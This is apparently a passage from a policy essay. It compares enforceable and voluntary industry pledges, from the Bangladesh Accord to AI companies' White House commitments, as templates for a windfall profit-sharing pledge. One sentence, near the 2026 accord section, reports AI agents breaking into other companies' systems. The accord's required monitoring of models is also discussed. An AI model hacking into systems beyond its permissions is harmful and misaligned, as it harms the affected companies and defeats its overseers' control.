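Companies can leave at each renewal. In April 2018, shortly before the first contract expired, only 144 brands had signed the next one, down from 222. IndustriALL's Jenny Holdcroft complained in Clean Clothes Campaign's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists* (2018) that the others were "getting a free ride", because they could buy from the safer factories without paying for the programme. Many of the others signed later, bringing the final total to more than 190.

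Four brands, including Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP, declined to renew the Pakistani agreement in 2026, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026). Campaigners protested outside a Hugo Boss shop in London that April. They could cite public repair plans showing that lockable gates and stored goods still blocked exits at one of the company's suppliers, according to FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* (2026). Campaigners can therefore use published inspections to put pressure even on companies that have left.

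The current Bangladesh agreement expires on December 31, 2026. Brands and unions said in April that they were preparing to negotiate its renewal.

### What a windfall pledge could copy

Most of the Accord's clauses have a plausible equivalent for an AI company.

| Accord | Windfall pledge |
|---|---|
| Unions can bring a claim | An established outside organisation signs the pledge and can bring a claim |
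| Inspectors visit factories | Auditors examine profits, new shares and sales of AI systems |
| Inspection reports are public | A yearly report shows what the firm owes and has paid |
| Brands make repairs affordable | The firm sets aside shares or cash to cover its payments |
| Brands drop unsafe suppliers | The firm sells important AI systems only to buyers that take on the pledge |
| Arbitrators settle disputes | Arbitrators settle disputes at a named place, under named rules |

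The choice of counterparty is probably the most important. IndustriALL and UNI existed before the Accord, had their own income, and answered to workers who might die if a brand ignored its duties. In *Questions and Answers on the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety* (2019), the Worker Rights Consortium argues that worker representatives need both the legal power to enforce an agreement and an equal say in running it. A windfall pledge is meant to benefit everyone on Earth, and no organisation represents them all. A new distributor created by the signatory, with no money until the windfall arrives, would be a poor substitute for a union. A large international charity, or a group of them, would be better, provided it did not depend on the company's donations. The signatory should also pay into a legal fund from the start, because a distributor cannot count on finding lawyers who will work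 for free against one of the world's richest companies.

Auditors should check not only profits but also large sales, licences and transfers within the corporate group as they happen, because a firm could sell its best AI system before the windfall. The clothing brands faced a similar problem with middlemen, and the International Accord's *CSSP Bangladesh Agreement* (2023) makes each brand responsible for ensuring that its agents support its obligations. Under a similar secrecy rule, an auditor could report that a firm had sold a system, and whether the buyer had accepted the pledge, without describing the technology.

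Small, regular duties are easier to enforce than one enormous payment decades away. A missed repair deadline is visible within months, and an engineer can estimate what the repair costs. Arbitrators do not have to guess the chance of a future windfall, as a court might have to under the Windfall Clause. A brand facing a $2.3 million claim also has little reason to keep fighting rather than settle. Since the brands must keep dealing with the same unions, a brand that cheats one year makes its dealings with them harder the next.

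However, a company that has paid $100 million a year for 20 years may still refuse to pay a windfall bill of $488 billion. Refusing would embarrass the company after that record, but its past payments would not reduce the bill. Renewals are also a danger, because an AI company that expected a windfall soon would let its pledge expire. Clothing brands can sign for three or five years at a time because their duties change little from one term to the next.

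Delivering shares in instalments would reduce both problems. Suppose a firm promises 5 percent of its shares over 20 years, a quarter of a percent each year. Every missed delivery would be a clear breach, and if the firm were listed, the amount owed could be calculated from its share price. If the firm stopped delivering after 12 years, the distributor would still hold 3 percent, ignoring dilution. The drawback is that to share a fifth of its windfall this way, a firm would have to give away about a fifth of the company before knowing whether a windfall would ever come.

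## Pledges without penalties: chemicals, banks and AI companies

The unions in Bangladesh could take a clothing brand to binding arbitration, but companies that make promises as a group usually face no such enforcement. A firm that breaks its promise may get bad publicity, and it can leave the group whenever it likes. Chemical makers, banks and AI developers have all made promises on these terms. The chemical industry's promise is the oldest, so economists have had time to measure its effects.

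### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, because most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, as King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt.

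The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. A company had to follow certain procedures but chose its own targets. In principle, it could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for breaking the codes, partly because antitrust rules limit how far competitors may punish each other.

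King and Lenox tested the programme with the emissions reports that American law requires from larger plants, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. A plant's score was the gap between that estimate and its actual emissions, so a firm did not score badly just because it was large or made a dirty product.

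Large firms, well-known firms and firms with worse scores were more likely to be members. Members' scores then improved more slowly than non-members', by 0.045 points a year, which is small compared with the typical spread of 0.8 points between firms. The gap was no longer statistically significant when each firm was compared only with itself over time, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

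The programme looks worse in their comparison of the years before and after 1990. Non-members' yearly emissions cuts grew by about 11 percentage points after it began, while members' grew by only about 2. The difference remains significant when each firm is compared with its own earlier record.

Firms chose whether to join, which makes all these results hard to interpret. If firms with hard-to-clean plants joined more often, their slow progress might reflect the plants rather than the programme. To help separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used regulatory pressure on each firm's other plants. If regulators force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but its plant in Louisiana does not get any cleaner as a result. The method assumes that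 cleaner technology does not spread between a firm's plants. If it does, membership should look more effective than it was.

The version they published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 percent a year, so this increase offset more than three years of reductions. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because an earlier draft found no average effect on pollution intensity in most versions of the calculation and a rise of 7 to 9 percent in a few.

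Members did apparently have fewer accidents over the same period, with estimates ranging from about 0.7 to 3 fewer per year for every 100 plants. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and becomes widely known, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, who may not notice them.

### How weak firms used the label

King and Lenox use the term "smoke screen" to explain how a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution. Without a common programme, each company would have answered its critics in its own way, and outsiders could have learned from the differences. Once more than a hundred companies had adopted the same codes, their answers looked alike. A member could also defend itself after an accident by showing that it had followed accepted practice. With less pressure from outside, a dirty firm could spend less on cleaning up.

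A made-up example shows how this could ruin a label. Suppose a label is worth $10 million to each member if all are careful, and proportionately less if only some are. Careful firms spend $6 million each to meet its standards. Ten careful firms join and gain $4 million each. A careless firm then joins, spends nothing, and gains about $9 million. Once seven careless firms have joined, the label is worth about $5.9 million to each member, which is less than the careful firms spend, so they would do better to leave. Economists call this adverse selection, because the label attracts the firms that deserve it least.

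King and Lenox found no such exodus. The firms that joined or left between 1991 and 1996 were much like the existing members. Careful chemical companies may have stayed because the trade association also lobbied for them, or because leaving would have looked bad.

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member, which should make it harder for a company to belong without keeping its pledges. Certification started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents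 either.

The likely reason is that the auditors checked management systems, not emissions, so a company with modest goals and good records could pass. The programme also had less left to add, because laws and regulations covered 75 percent of its original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to a 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado.

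The American nuclear industry's inspection body had stronger backing. King and Lenox note that it twice passed its findings about a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later concluded, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care's auditors provided the checks, but a company that failed an audit still faced few consequences.

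### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost its members, unlike Responsible Care, which kept its members even though it changed little about their pollution. Banks founded the alliance in 2021 with United Nations backing and promised to bring their lending and investments to net zero by 2050, meaning that removals would balance any remaining carbon emissions. They also had to align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius, according to Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members with more than 40 percent of the world's banking assets (Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down*, 2025), and any of them could leave at any time without paying anything.

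Joining the alliance was good publicity in 2021, but it soon became a political risk in the United States. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general began investigating six large American banks over their membership. Some members of Congress alleged that membership broke antitrust law (Insurance Journal, 2025). In November 2024, Donald Trump, who had campaigned on expanding oil and gas production, won the presidential election.

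Goldman Sachs left on December 6. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley followed, and JPMorgan Chase left on January 7, 2025. The six largest American banks had all left within 32 days. Four big Canadian banks withdrew ten days later. A sister group for asset managers suspended its activities that January after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left, according to ESG Dive (2025).

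The alliance tried to keep its other members by asking less of them. In April it gave banks more flexibility in setting climate targets, as Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reported. It also dropped the strict requirement to align with 1.5 degrees. But HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. On August 27 the alliance's steering group asked members to vote on whether to replace the membership body with a set of guidance, and on October 3 the alliance closed. Its guidance on climate targets remains available to any bank.

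Weaker rules did little to address the banks' main problem, which was that membership itself had become a target. Each departure also made the next one easier. Suppose six banks belong to an alliance, and hostile officials can impose $60 million in total costs, split among the banks that remain. The first bank to leave loses $15 million from angry customers. The second shares the blame and loses $7.5 million, the third loses $5 million, and so on.

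| Banks still in the alliance | Cost to each bank of staying | Cost of being the next to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $10 million | $15 million |
| 5 | $12 million | $7.5 million |
| 4 | $15 million | $5 million |
| 3 | $20 million | $3.75 million |
| 2 | $30 million | $3 million |
| 1 | $60 million | $2.5 million |

No bank wants to leave while the other five stay. But if one leaves for its own reasons, each of the rest would rather leave too. This is an assurance problem in reverse, since one departure is enough to make the whole group leave.

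The speed of the American exits fits this pattern but does not prove it, because the election changed the position of all six banks at once. The later departures are better evidence. Barclays said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans. Canada's government was not attacking the alliance, although Canadian banks do a lot of business in the United States and may have worried about officials there.

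Several of the departing banks said they would keep their own climate targets. They may mean it, but a bank that weakens its own target attracts less attention than one that breaks a common rule.

### What AI companies promised in 2023

AI developers have made joint pledges about safety, but not about profits. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Eight more signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, but nobody had the job of checking whether they did.

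Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item required. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

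The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish something.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made images and audio | 92 percent |
| Reporting publicly on abilities and limits | 64 percent |
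| Research on risks to society | 55 percent |
| Sharing information about risks | 53 percent |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 35 percent |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35 percent |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34 percent |
| Protecting model weights | 17 or 23 percent |

The top score overstates how well the industry did, because half of the companies made no image or audio models and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84 percent. Wang and colleagues give two figures for model weights because they score Palantir, a data analysis company, at zero in one part of the paper and 100 percent in another. Model weights are the weakest area by either figure.

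A company can score low because it disclosed little, even if it kept its promise. This matters most for model weights, because a developer that explained exactly how it guards them would help thieves. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the 34 percent score on reporting flaws. A company that pays outsiders to find problems wants them to know about the offer, so the low score there probably reflects inaction.

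A high score does not show that the promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, but they might have done so anyway because it is good advertising. To measure the effect of the commitments, researchers would need to know what the companies would have done without them.

### The White House accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Nvidia and five American AI developers signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding". In the several months before the signing, AI agents from different developers had broken into other companies' systems.

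The accord has four parts. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team should make sure the controls work, and an independent outside auditor should also assess them. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

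The pledge has no penalties. It also does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, called the arrangement "grading each other's homework" and thought it better than each company grading only its own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

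Outside auditors are a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments. But they will assess whether a company's controls work as intended, much as Responsible Care's auditors assessed management systems. A company with weak controls might pass if those controls work as designed. None of the four measures requires a company to publish its auditors' findings, so outsiders may know little more than they did in 2023.

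So far the companies have mostly set dates. After they met administration officials on December 3, the White House announced that each would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are due to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. None of these dates has passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies are complying. The December 31 deadline will be easy to check if they name their auditors.

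OpenAI held back a model, Astra 6.1, after it fell short of safety standards in internal tests. The company announced this the day before the signing, so the decision cannot be credited to the accord. It suggests, though, that a developer will sometimes act on its own tests without any outside penalty.

### The case for soft commitments

Even an unenforceable promise can change what people expect of an industry. After 1990, the chemical companies outside Responsible Care sped up their emissions cuts much more than its members did. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, it did some good, mostly by prompting those companies to cut emissions faster.

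A voluntary promise can also prepare the way for a law. Lawmakers can see which measures are practical, and companies that already follow a rule have less reason to fight it. The 2026 accord mentions that its steps might become law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the earlier White House commitments among the existing foundations for federal rules on advanced AI. Those commitments also outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor cancelled.

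But companies can also use a promise to delay a law. The political scientist Michael Givel, who studied confidential documents from the chemical association, argued that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to hold off regulation. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* similarly describes the 2026 accord as an alternative to immediate regulation. The chemical industry's experience is mildly reassuring, since the law came to cover most of Responsible Care's activities within 14 years, though it might have done so sooner without the programme.

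The best argument for soft commitments may be that critics can quote them. Wang and colleagues could score companies against their commitments only because the companies had written them down. Scoring works much better when a commitment is specific and easy to check, such as a promise to pay people who report flaws in AI models. It is hard to say what would count as breaking a promise to "advance privacy".

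### What a windfall pledge would share and avoid

A promise to share future profits would have several of the same weaknesses. A developer with little chance of a windfall would give up almost nothing by signing, yet it could call itself a signatory alongside a company that might one day owe hundreds of billions of dollars. Customers and officials would need to check the size and terms of each pledge as well as who had signed.

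Political pressure could also break up a group of signatories. An American government that disliked sending money abroad could threaten their contracts, as officials threatened the banks, and each withdrawal would leave the remaining signatories more exposed. The banks' alliance lasted less than five years under these conditions, and a windfall may take decades to arrive. A binding contract would make leaving harder. Without one, a company might abandon its pledge even without political pressure, as the removal of OpenAI's profit cap suggests.

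A gift of shares avoids much of this because a company can complete it in a day. Goldman Sachs ended its obligations to the banking alliance by leaving it. But if an AI company gives 5 percent of its shares to an independent charity, the charity still owns them even if the company later regrets the gift or new managers want the shares back. A hostile government would have to confiscate the charity's property instead of pressuring the company.

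Gifts of shares are also much easier to check than pollution or AI safety. A shareholder register shows whether a company has made the gift, and if the company is listed, its share price shows what the gift is worth. There is no need to weight 246 chemicals by toxicity or guess what a company's silence means. A careless or stingy firm therefore cannot easily go unnoticed among generous rivals.

These advantages depend on the company giving up control of the shares. Anthropic has not done this, because it owns the fund to which it committed its 5 percent. Even an independent recipient might spend the money slowly or badly, and its spending plans could be no more binding than the promises in the 2026 accord.

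A gift of shares also secures only the amount given. If a company gives away 5 percent of its shares today and promises another 15 percent once the windfall comes, the larger part is still only a promise, and it could fail as the banks' targets for 2050 did.
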